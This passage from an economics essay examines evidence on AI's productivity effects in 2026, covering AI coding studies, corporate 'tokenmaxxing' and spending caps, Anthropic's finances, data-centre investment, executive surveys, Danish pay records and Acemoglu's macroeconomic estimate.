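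There is little sign in the records that developers split one change into three, although a target like this gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is less certain, because developers decided for themselves when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Under stricter statistical methods, the average gain from adoption falls from about 42% to about 14%, and under one of them it could be zero.

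The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though productive people may just use more AI. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. The smaller increase in older codebases fits METR's early trial, where people worked on mature software they knew well.

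Spending on Claude Code grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly bill per developer rose from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, from under $2 to around $19. That increase matters to anyone setting a company-wide token budget. But if an engineer costs an employer $12,000 a month, $856 is about 7% of that, so a real productivity gain of more than about 7% would cover the bill.

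### Who reads the code

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many on average. The company handled the increase mostly by having software review them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
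| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took around 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, even after the researchers adjusted for size.

Despite the thinner checking, the share of reverts, in which a team undoes a change it has already merged, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence against slow damage, because teams usually revert a change when it breaks something obvious, and a program can become steadily harder to understand without breaking.

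Code review is also a way for colleagues to learn how the program works, by reading each other's changes. If software reads the changes instead, they don't learn this, and the team might not notice the problem until something fails and nobody can explain the code.

### Harder code to change

Complex code has many branches and interdependent parts, so a programmer has to understand more before she can change it safely. Several studies that He and colleagues cite suggest that AI makes this problem worse. Some of the same researchers had earlier studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and found a brief increase in speed and a longer-lasting increase in complexity. Other studies found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt (shortcuts that someone will have to fix later), and that maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

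The evidence is mixed. In a controlled experiment, also cited by He and colleagues, developers who had to extend code that others had written with AI found it no harder to work with than code written without AI. The experiment may have been too short or too controlled to reproduce what happens in a large program over years. But in studies of real projects, it is hard to tell whether AI made the code more complex or whether ambitious teams, whose code would have become more complex anyway, adopted AI.

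If complexity does build up, today's measurements overstate the gain. Demirer and his co-authors stop measuring 30 weeks after adoption, and the study by He has only a few months of data from the period of heaviest use. A team could appear 50% faster for a year and then spend the next year simplifying the code it had written.

### Whether better agents will clear the bottleneck

Code review may be slow only because people still do it, and Demirer and colleagues expect this bottleneck to ease as AI improves. Autocomplete helped only with typing, interactive agents helped to prepare commits and pull requests, and autonomous agents now open pull requests themselves. In their model, a tool that helps near the end of the process raises final output more than an equally powerful one that helps at the start, because fewer human steps remain to reduce the gain. They also found that, among people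 who had already been using Claude Code for months, its effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

He and colleagues found no similar jump after three model releases. But by then so few of the company's developers worked without AI that almost no one was left for comparison. Both studies' records of developers' work end by April 2026, before Fable 5, which nearly halved the time needed in METR's latest pilot.

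Automatic review has already removed part of the queue at the company that He studied. The most important thing to test is whether the software checked the code or just let it through, and the researchers note that evaluation of AI reviewers is only beginning. An employer could test this by having experienced engineers closely read a random sample of approved pull requests and count the faults that the software missed. Agents that can find and repair over-complicated code might also reduce the maintenance problem, though none of these studies measured that.

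Some of the limits have nothing to do with code. Someone has to decide whether the shop should deliver to islands and what a fair price would be. In the formula with equal weights and movable time, free and instant coding raises output at most about 2.5-fold, because those decisions then take up the whole day. For larger gains, AI would have to make the decisions too, or help people make them much faster. Customers would also have to want the resulting software, and evidence from the app stores suggests that they mostly have not wanted what was added there.

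## The 2026 push to maximise AI use at work, and the retreat

The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output counted finished changes. By early 2026 some larger technology companies were tracking a cruder measure, the number of tokens each employee used. People called the practice "tokenmaxxing", using as many tokens as possible and treating heavy use as a sign of productivity. A token is about three quarters of a word, so a million tokens is more text than *War and Peace*. An AI agent that keeps rereading a large program can use that many in an afternoon.

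### From leaderboards to spending caps

Amazon ranked employees by token use on a leaderboard, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). Meta also ran an internal competition that rewarded token use (Associated Press, *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades*, ABC News, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. In May, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing startups would build. Both men had a commercial interest in higher token use, since Nvidia makes the chips that produce tokens and OpenAI sells the tokens.

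The high costs became clear within months. In March the New York Times reported that one employee at one company was spending more than $150,000 a month on AI. On 2 June TechCrunch reported that Uber had used up its AI budget in four months and had capped each employee at $1,500 a month. Shortly before, a senior Uber executive had said the company saw no clear productivity gains to match the cost. By the middle of June Amazon and Meta had dropped their leaderboards, and by late July the Associated Press described tokenmaxxing as a fad in decline.

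Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that token costs at the big companies her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. If that bill doubled every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year. The Claude Code bill per developer also doubled about every two months at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

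Uber's cap was generous by ordinary standards and restrained only its heaviest users. It allows $18,000 per employee a year, fifty times the list price of a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and well above what the company with the doubling order was spending per developer. But it is only about 7% of what Huang recommended. Ramp, a firm that handles companies' card payments and invoices, found that the heaviest-spending businesses paid around $7,500 per employee a month, five times Uber's limit.

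Some of the loudest criticism came from competitors promoting their own companies' alternatives. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said American businesses were privately "livid" about paying so much for tokens that created no value. Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned that customers of the leading AI models hand over their data as well as their money.

### What happens when tokens become a target

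A token count measures what an employee consumed, so ranking programmers by tokens is like ranking delivery drivers by how much fuel they use. High fuel use may be a fair sign of a busy driver until a bonus depends on it. Then some drivers will take longer routes or leave the engine running. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

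Suppose two programmers each use an AI agent to correct the same delivery charge. One tells the agent which file to look at, and it finishes the job with 200,000 tokens. The other gives a vague instruction, and the agent fails three times before it succeeds, using 500,000 tokens on each of the four attempts. The second programmer scores ten times as high and costs ten times as much. A third programmer, who notices that a colleague fixed the error last week, scores zero because she uses no tokens.

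Employees can also easily use up tokens on purpose, by setting an agent to summarise documents that nobody will read or picking the most expensive model for a two-line email. Wang says many people already default to Claude Opus for everything, including emails, without any prize for doing so. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, also ran the headline that Amazon staff with AI quotas used it "for everything except work". That can't be literally true, but one would expect quotas to lead to this kind of behaviour.

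The employer loses information as well as money. When people are free to ignore a tool, regular use is some evidence that they find it helpful. Once managers reward use, the employer can't tell from the same figures whether people find the tool helpful or use it because they have to.

Usage targets are reasonable insofar as people have to try an unfamiliar tool for a while before they can tell what it is good for. The order to double output may have helped by getting developers started with Claude Code. But productive people may simply use more AI, in which case raising everyone else's token count to match would not make them as productive. A manager could sensibly use token counts to find people who have never opened the program, but the counts have little value for ranking everyone else.

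### The 95% and the 3%

Sceptics could already cite *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, which claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. It counted a custom or task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said the tool had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit.

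The 95% failure rate is oddly calculated as a share of all the organisations in the study, including those that never tried a tool of this kind. Of these organisations, 60% had looked at such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had successfully put one into use. The failures therefore include the 40% that never considered a tool and another 40% that considered one but did not try it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded, which is poor but not shocking for new business software. Many headlines wrongly reported that 95% of pilots failed.

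General chatbots did better in the same study, with nearly 40% of organisations deploying them. Most of the employees surveyed used personal AI accounts for work, whether or not their employer had bought any AI tools. The people interviewed were not a random sample. The study also assessed results about six months after a pilot, which is early if companies have to reorganise before they benefit from a tool. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and it recommended more capable agents as the remedy. The data end in June 2025, so the 95% figure does not cover the agents that companies were using in 2026.

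Headlines then featured a different figure, from the research and advisory company Gartner. At a conference for human resources (HR) managers in Orlando in October 2026, Gartner said that 97% of organisations were unable to achieve "desired cost savings through productivity alone". It also said that 38% of companies were over budget on AI and that 85% planned to spend even more the following year. TechSpot reported the presentation in *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), and *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (Gibson, 2026) gives the fullest account.

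The 97% would include a company that hoped to cut its costs by 20% and managed 12%, because the finding concerns "desired" savings. The headline of *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'* (Kelly, 2026) changed this to 3% of companies having recorded any savings, although the article's opening sentence keeps the original wording. Gibson gives sample sizes for two related Gartner surveys, of 297 HR chiefs and 1,865 employees, but none for the 97%. Nobody can say how bad the result is without knowing who answered and what savings they had hoped for.

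If the 3% and the 85% describe the same companies, at least 82% of them plan to spend more on AI after missing their savings goal. They may be acting sensibly, because a company can value better work or faster service, or expect the savings later. They may also be afraid to stop, as many of the chief executives in IBM's survey admitted. Gartner advises companies to give up on cost savings for now and use AI for things that were not possible before. That may be good advice, but success would be much harder to check than cost savings, which an accountant can verify.

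In 2025, 62% of employees said AI had saved them time, according to Gartner (2025), but 88% of HR leaders said their organisations had seen no significant business value from AI tools. Employees surveyed by Gartner in the second quarter of 2026 said that only 21% of the time AI freed up went into more innovative work. Some companies also lack the spending data to calculate a return. In another Gartner survey, about 11% of organisations did not know what the respondent's own department had spent on AI in 2025.

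A separate 3% figure comes from the AI-Driven Enterprise Institute, which examined nearly 17,000 AI projects at large American companies in the S&P 500 and found that 3% reported a financial result such as lower costs or new revenue. Stoller (2026), in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix*, adds that the share was about 2.5%, or about 12 projects, among the 479 that named Anthropic or its Claude models. Most of the reported benefits were time savings.

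Companies do not publish the results of every project, so the true share with a financial gain is probably higher than 3%. But they like to announce good news, and about 500 successes out of 17,000 is a poor record after three years. The successes tend to be narrow. Domino's now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices and promotions, work for which it used to pay consultants thousands of dollars a month. These figures come from Brainbase Labs, which runs the agents, and they don't show whether the work is equally good. Even if the agents did the job only half as well, the saving would probably justify the switch.

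### What the buyers did next

If AI were useless to businesses, spending on it should have fallen once the leaderboards closed and managers started reading the bills. Anthropic is a good company to check because it sells mainly to businesses and published its accounts in October 2026, before listing its shares.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | | about $1.7 billion loss |
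| Second quarter | $11.5 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Fortune (2026) reports the first-quarter revenue and puts revenue in the second quarter of 2025 at only $787 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the third-quarter revenue, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the later operating results. The first-quarter loss follows from the nine-month total given by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies.

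Customers paid Anthropic nearly 50% more in July to September, the first full quarter after Uber's cap, than in the previous quarter. Growth still slowed sharply. Spending limits may be one reason, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts more weight on competition, because customers disliked some of Anthropic's models that summer and OpenAI had released a strong one.

Most of this revenue is easy to cancel. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Usage-based revenue is better evidence of demand than the number of Copilot seats, many of which may go unused, but a company that rewards token use can run up a large bill without producing useful work.

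Discounts weaken the evidence somewhat. Anthropic has been offering cheaper tokens to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. By June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is less than Anthropic took in that quarter alone, so most of its revenue did not depend on such contracts.

Sacra gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as zero. This isn't a renewal rate. If ten customers paid $100 each, then five left and the other five raised their spending to $1,800 each, retention would be 900% even though half the customers had gone. Because the figure compares one year with the next, it also includes the tokenmaxxing months and can't show separately what customers did after them.

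Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. More than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 in the year to September. They paid about $2.2 million on average and supplied 74% of its revenue. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. When these large customers build Claude into their own products, Anthropic's revenue from them depends on whether buyers find those products worth paying for.

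Ramp's index gives a wider view because it tracks payments by many businesses to many AI suppliers. Payment records are more reliable than what executives remember in a survey, but businesses that use Ramp are not typical of all employers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time on Ramp's data. The change suggests that buyers compare products rather than just buying the best-known AI. It is consistent both with real value and with companies copying each other.

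All this suggests that business demand for AI was more than a fashion. Companies' AI bills kept growing after the leaderboards were gone. But revenue reflects what buyers expect to gain, and for most buyers nobody has measured whether they are right. A company with a spending cap could help measure this by setting a higher limit for some randomly chosen teams, then comparing what they finish with what the other teams finish.

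### Cheaper AI and bigger bills

AI has been getting cheaper very quickly, so complaints about its soaring cost are easy to misread. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", the research group Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and a far faster decline than Epoch's average.

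A company's AI bill is the price per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year and the bill doubles, the company is getting 26 times as many tasks of that difficulty done, assuming it still buys the same level of ability.

Lower prices usually don't reduce what a company spends on AI. Epoch tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while many companies switch to the newest model as soon as it comes out, whatever its price. They also give it longer jobs, in which an agent uses tokens at every step. Both habits can be worthwhile, but they use up the savings from lower prices.

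A company can cut its AI bill by sending easy requests to cheaper models, which the industry calls model routing. If three quarters of its spending goes on requests that a model at a tenth of the price could handle, routing would cut the bill by about two thirds. In July, the Associated Press found companies looking for routing tools.

Falling prices help buyers but are a problem for AI companies. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of the appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Landymore raises the opposite worry, that AI companies are subsidising tokens to win customers and will later have to charge more. Anthropic's accounts don't support this in its own case. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, about 15% of its revenue, so it isn't losing money on each token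 it sells. But it still needs to charge well above the cost of serving, because it spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models.

### Data centres and the case for a bubble

Sellers have committed far more money than buyers. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft alone invested $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, about half its revenue.

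By a rough calculation, customers would have to pay about $175 billion a year for five years, plus the cost of electricity and staff, to justify the spending of 2026 alone. This assumes that $700 billion of assets last five years on average, losing $140 billion of value a year, and that a 10% return on the average amount still tied up adds $35 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, and only part of that reaches the owners of data centres. OpenAI and other customers also pay those owners, and some of the buildings and chips serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing. Even so, AI revenue has to keep growing fast for the investment to be profitable.

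A bubble usually means investment or a share price that realistic future profits cannot justify. One argument for calling this a bubble is that what AI companies owe doesn't match what their customers owe them. Rijo reports that Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing had reached $895.4 billion by its November filing. Spread evenly over seven years, that would be about $128 billion a year, nearly twice its current revenue. Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not anyone uses its models, while its customers can leave. It said in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet these commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

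The money also moves in a circle. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from them, and those purchases help to justify building more data centres. If businesses outside the circle stopped paying, everyone inside it would suffer. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at around a trillion dollars, about fifteen times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, which leaves little room for disappointing results. Meta's shares fell in October after it raised its investment plans to as much as $145 billion and said its cash had turned negative, presumably meaning it was spending more than its business brought in.

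The case against a bubble is stronger than it was for the unprofitable internet companies of 1999. Microsoft earned $36.6 billion in the quarter to September and can pay for much of its building from profits. Its cloud business grew by 48% and has struggled to bring enough computing capacity online, whereas overbuilding would be expected to leave buildings empty. Anthropic made an operating profit in one quarter and a small loss in the next. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94 billion is an accounting charge, which arose mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares became more valuable. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

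Full data centres are weaker evidence than they look, however, because tokenmaxxing helped fill them. Demand that depends on a rising share of companies' budgets can grow quickly for a few years and then stop growing when the budgets do. AI spending fits the looser definition of hype, since it is running ahead of the measured effects. Whether it is also a bubble depends on future revenue, and the evidence doesn't justify certainty either way.

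A crash would not make the models less useful, just as the dot-com crash did not make the internet less useful, and buyers would probably have cheap computing for a while. That benefit would be shorter-lived than the one the Victorians got from their railways, because AI chips are out of date within several years, whereas trains ran on the lines of the 1840s for generations.

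## What executives, payrolls and national statistics show about AI

To find out whether AI is producing gains across companies and countries, economists have surveyed executives, compared the pay of workers who do and don't use chatbots, and checked national figures for a change in output per hour. This broader evidence is needed because a company's spending on AI reflects only the gains it hopes for, and a trial measures a tool's effect on only one kind of work.

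### Nine in ten executives report no effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks run the panels in the first three countries, which helps persuade busy people to answer.

About 69% of the firms used AI, ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. The definition of AI was broad, covering robots and driverless vehicles as well as software that writes text, which 41% of firms used. A US Census Bureau survey put the share of American businesses using AI at 18% in December 2025, so the figure depends heavily on what a survey asks. Hours of use are more informative. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. If they save an hour for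 every three they spend using it, as American workers report, they save an average of half an hour a week.

When asked about the previous three years, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, meaning its sales per employee. The average reported gain across all firms was 0.29%. This result deserves more weight than NANDA's 95% or Gartner's 97% because it comes from a large sample and a plain question.

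"No effect" probably means none that an executive could notice. Sales per employee can easily change by several percent a year with prices and demand, and company accounts don't list AI's contribution separately, so a gain of half a percent would go unnoticed. Also, most of the three years, which began in late 2022, passed before AI agents were in common use.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years, though 60% expect no effect. The average is 2.3% for Americans, 1.9% for the British, and 0.9% for Germans and Australians. The executives chose from a list of ranges, and the researchers counted a gain of less than 5% as 2.5% and a gain of more than 5% as 7.5%. The 12% of executives who expect a gain of more than 5% therefore account for more than half of the overall average. If they actually expect 10%, that average would be about 1.7%.

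Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that executives on the American and British panels have been good at predicting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But executives can check their sales forecasts against their accounts and learn from their mistakes, and the accounts don't show how much of the sales came from AI. In Britain, the expected three-year gain rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% by the following winter, and nobody can check either forecast before 2028. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) reports that American employees are less hopeful than their bosses and expect a gain of 0.9% at their firms.

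### Two measures from the same finance chiefs

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives from November 2025 to January 2026 and measured AI's effect in two ways.

The stated gain is the executive's direct answer about how much AI changed output per worker. For the implied gain, the executive estimates how much AI changed the firm's revenue and how much it changed the number of employees, and the researchers subtract one from the other:

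implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1% and cut employment by 0.5%, the implied gain is 1.5%.

| Gain due to AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, average | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied, average | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Stated, median firm | 0% | 3% |
| Implied, median firm | 0% | 0% |

The median finance chief expected AI to raise output per worker by 3% in 2026, while the median firm expected no change in revenue per worker.

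Some of the gap can arise even when productivity gains are real and immediate. If an accounts department closes the monthly books in four days instead of six, its staff get more done, but the company sells nothing extra and employs the same people, so the gain implied by revenue per worker is zero. Similarly, if a translation agency doubles its pages per worker and competition halves the price per page, revenue per worker stays the same and customers receive the whole benefit.

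The answer scale also contributes. Executives could choose "little to no change", which counts as zero, or an increase of 1 to 5%, which counts as 3%. A finance chief who thinks AI raised output per worker by 2% and revenue by 0.8% could easily end up with a stated gain of 3% and an implied gain of zero.

### Delay or optimism

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects a delay. Staff finish tasks faster soon after a firm adopts AI, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and better products take a while to bring in money, an argument known as the productivity J-curve. The researchers note that the stated gain for 2025 nearly equals the implied gain for 2026 in each of the four broad sectors they studied, which would be expected if revenue followed about a year later.

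The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. They expect the revenue to arrive, but executives who were too optimistic about AI would give the same pair of answers.

The executives generally have a good forecasting record. Baslandze and colleagues compared the executives' forecasts of revenue, prices, wages and unit costs with what happened at their firms in 14 industries between 2022 and 2025, and the averages matched closely. This is evidence against habitual optimism, but it reveals little about how well they judge AI's effects. An executive can predict total revenue correctly and still credit too much of it to a new tool. The programmers in METR's first trial knew their work well and still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

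The implied gain is also a soft measure, since it rests on executives' opinions about revenue and staffing, and the wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. American executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported a gain in sales per employee of 0.24% to 0.29% over three years. The finance chiefs' answers implied 0.6% for 2025 alone, though the two samples contain different firms.

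I think both delay and optimism are at work, but we can't tell from the survey how much each contributes. Surveying the same firms again at the end of 2026 would help to separate them. If they report that AI did raise revenue per worker by about 1.8%, the delay was real. If they report 0.6% again and now expect the 1.8% in 2027, optimism is the better explanation.

The source of the extra revenue also matters. The implied gains were largest at firms that rated new products or reaching customers as important reasons to invest in AI, and there was no reliable link with cutting labour costs. A new product can make the whole economy richer, but better marketing may just take customers from a competitor, leaving the national total unchanged.

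### Rented AI and bought computers

As in the computer boom of the 1990s, large firms adopted AI first, users felt the benefits before they appeared in the statistics, and routine clerical work was the most exposed. The finance chiefs expect the share of their employees who do such work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028. They expect AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight growth at small ones.

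The main difference is that companies in the 1990s bought their computers and much of their software, while AI customers mostly rent the machines.

| | Computers in the 1990s | AI at the typical firm, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user firm pays for | Its own hardware and software | Mainly subscriptions, services and training |
| Share of the productivity gain from added capital | Roughly half | About 15% |
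| Where the heavy investment happens | Largely at the firms that use the technology | At a few technology companies that build data centres |

Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at firms with 500 or more employees. The median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, less than the list price of a one-year Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

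The 15% comes from the usual calculation of total factor productivity, applied to output per worker. The contribution of added capital is the growth in capital per worker multiplied by capital's share of income, which is about 0.3 in most service industries. Added capital therefore accounts for a little under 0.3 points of the 1.8% gain that executives implied for 2026, and all other factors account for the remaining 1.5 points.

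Those 1.5 points measure more than efficiency. A server that a firm buys counts as capital, but the fee for renting one counts as an expense, so whatever the rented server contributes ends up in "everything else". Baslandze and colleagues tried counting part of AI spending as capital and got similar results, presumably because most firms spend so little on AI. Their calculation also uses revenue, so an increase in prices looks the same as an increase in worker efficiency.

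A small firm can rent AI the same day, without buying equipment, and cancel a month later. That should help AI spread faster than computers did, but it doesn't speed up the slow work of retraining staff and changing procedures. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment company Apollo, argues that competition is also different this time. In the 1980s, he says, an innovator in information technology could charge monopoly prices until rivals caught up, whereas AI developers already compete fiercely (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*). If he is right, users should keep more of the benefit than they did then.

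### What Danish pay records show

The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard used pay records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, and found no effect on pay or hours. It covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in occupations where chatbots ought to matter early, such as software development, marketing, teaching and office work.

The study first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. According to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, workers reported saving 2.8% of their time, about 67 minutes in a 40-hour week. American users reported saving 5.4% in a survey from the same period.

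By the end of 2024, chatbot users earned more than similar colleagues who did not use chatbots, by about 9% where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4% where it did not. Humlum and Vestergaard followed the same people back to before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and found that the whole difference already existed. The gap arose because better-paid workers were more likely to take up chatbots, not because chatbots raised their pay.

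The lack of a measurable pay rise is weaker evidence against a productivity gain than headlines suggested. If employers had passed on half of a 2.8% time saving, pay would have risen by 1.4%. The March 2026 version of the study rules out only average effects on pay above 2%, so a rise of that size remains possible. The first version put that limit at 1%.

Pay may also not rise with productivity. An employer who doesn't know that someone works faster has no reason to pay them more, and collective agreements set teachers' pay regardless of how they use chatbots. But pay didn't change for software developers or marketers either, and they negotiate individually. Workers may also have overestimated how much time they saved, though few believed that chatbots had affected their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard report that 98% of users said chatbots had had no effect on their earnings.

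Some of the saved time went into work that chatbots had created. About 8% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers did promote them. Some of these tasks increase output, such as drafting extra product descriptions, while others only deal with the consequences of AI, such as checking whether a chatbot wrote a student's homework. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work of this kind.

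The registers show a difference only in job changes. Compared with non-users, chatbot users became more likely to have moved into a new occupation after ChatGPT's release, especially IT support. The earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But most of those other Danes stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation because the new job pays better. A comparison with non-users who also moved would be a better test of whether chatbots contributed to the earnings growth.

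The 2026 version has a new title and a reworked analysis, but its pay records still end in December 2024, so it can't show the effects of the agents of 2025 and 2026. American payroll data are more recent and look more worrying. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. The Danish decline could therefore have had another cause, such as higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring. The American figure does not separate firms that use AI from firms that don't, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive.

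### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Forecasts for the whole economy differ far more than the surveys do. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total factor productivity from making some tasks cheaper is approximately those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average cost saving. If haircuts are 1% of the economy and new clippers cut their cost by 20%, productivity rises by about 0.2%.

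*AI Economics* (2026) splits the calculation for AI into four factors. Acemoglu's values are roughly these:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with, weighted by wages | 20% |
| Part of those tasks where using AI will pay within ten years | 23% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% |
| Labour's share of the cost of the tasks | 53% |

The top two factors multiply to 4.6% of the economy, and the bottom two to a cost saving of about 14.4%. Multiplying these results gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, which Acemoglu treats as an upper limit. In an earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes, his estimate fell below 0.55% once he allowed for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. He has said such a gain is better than zero but disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

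The arithmetic is sound, so critics have mostly disputed the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a wider range of published figures into the same formula in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). Their results run from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Tyler Cowen, who writes for Marginal Revolution, also considers about 0.7 points a year plausible. At Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4%, that would require AI to affect about half of the economy's tasks within ten years. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs gave a higher estimate of 1.5 points a year for labour productivity.

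The 23% is the most doubtful of Acemoglu's inputs. It comes from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system, while a chatbot subscription costs a few dollars a week. The 27% is an average from early trials of generative AI, including the customer support study, which used software from 2020. Better models could raise both numbers. If the 23% doubled and the 27% became 40%, the ten-year gain would be about 2%. That is three times the original estimate but only 0.2 percentage points a year, so in this formula better models produce a boom only if they also reach many more tasks.

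Critics also argue that the formula leaves out AI's most important effects. It values existing tasks done more cheaply, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises the paper for dismissing AI's effect on research in a single sentence. If AI speeds up research, it could raise growth year after year. The post suggests that research which relies more on computing could double the rate of productivity growth. Acemoglu argues that discoveries made with AI are unlikely to change the economy much within ten years. The finance chiefs give the critics some support, because they connect AI's gains with new products more than with lower costs.

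By the second quarter of 2026, American workers reported that AI was saving 2.2% of all work hours. If all that time became extra output, total factor productivity would be about 1.2% higher, nearly twice Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade. So either the limit is too low, or people overestimate their savings, or much of the saved time produces nothing that statisticians count. The Danish and British studies suggest that the last two explanations account for a good part of the gap.

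### Output per hour

In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is faster than the growth of 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995 but slower than the 2.7% a year in the late 1990s.

We can't tell from the 2.1% growth rate how much AI contributed, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. Growth could plausibly have been 1.5%, in which case AI added 0.6 points, the same as the finance chiefs' implied gain for 2025, or it could have been 2.1% anyway, in which case AI added nothing.

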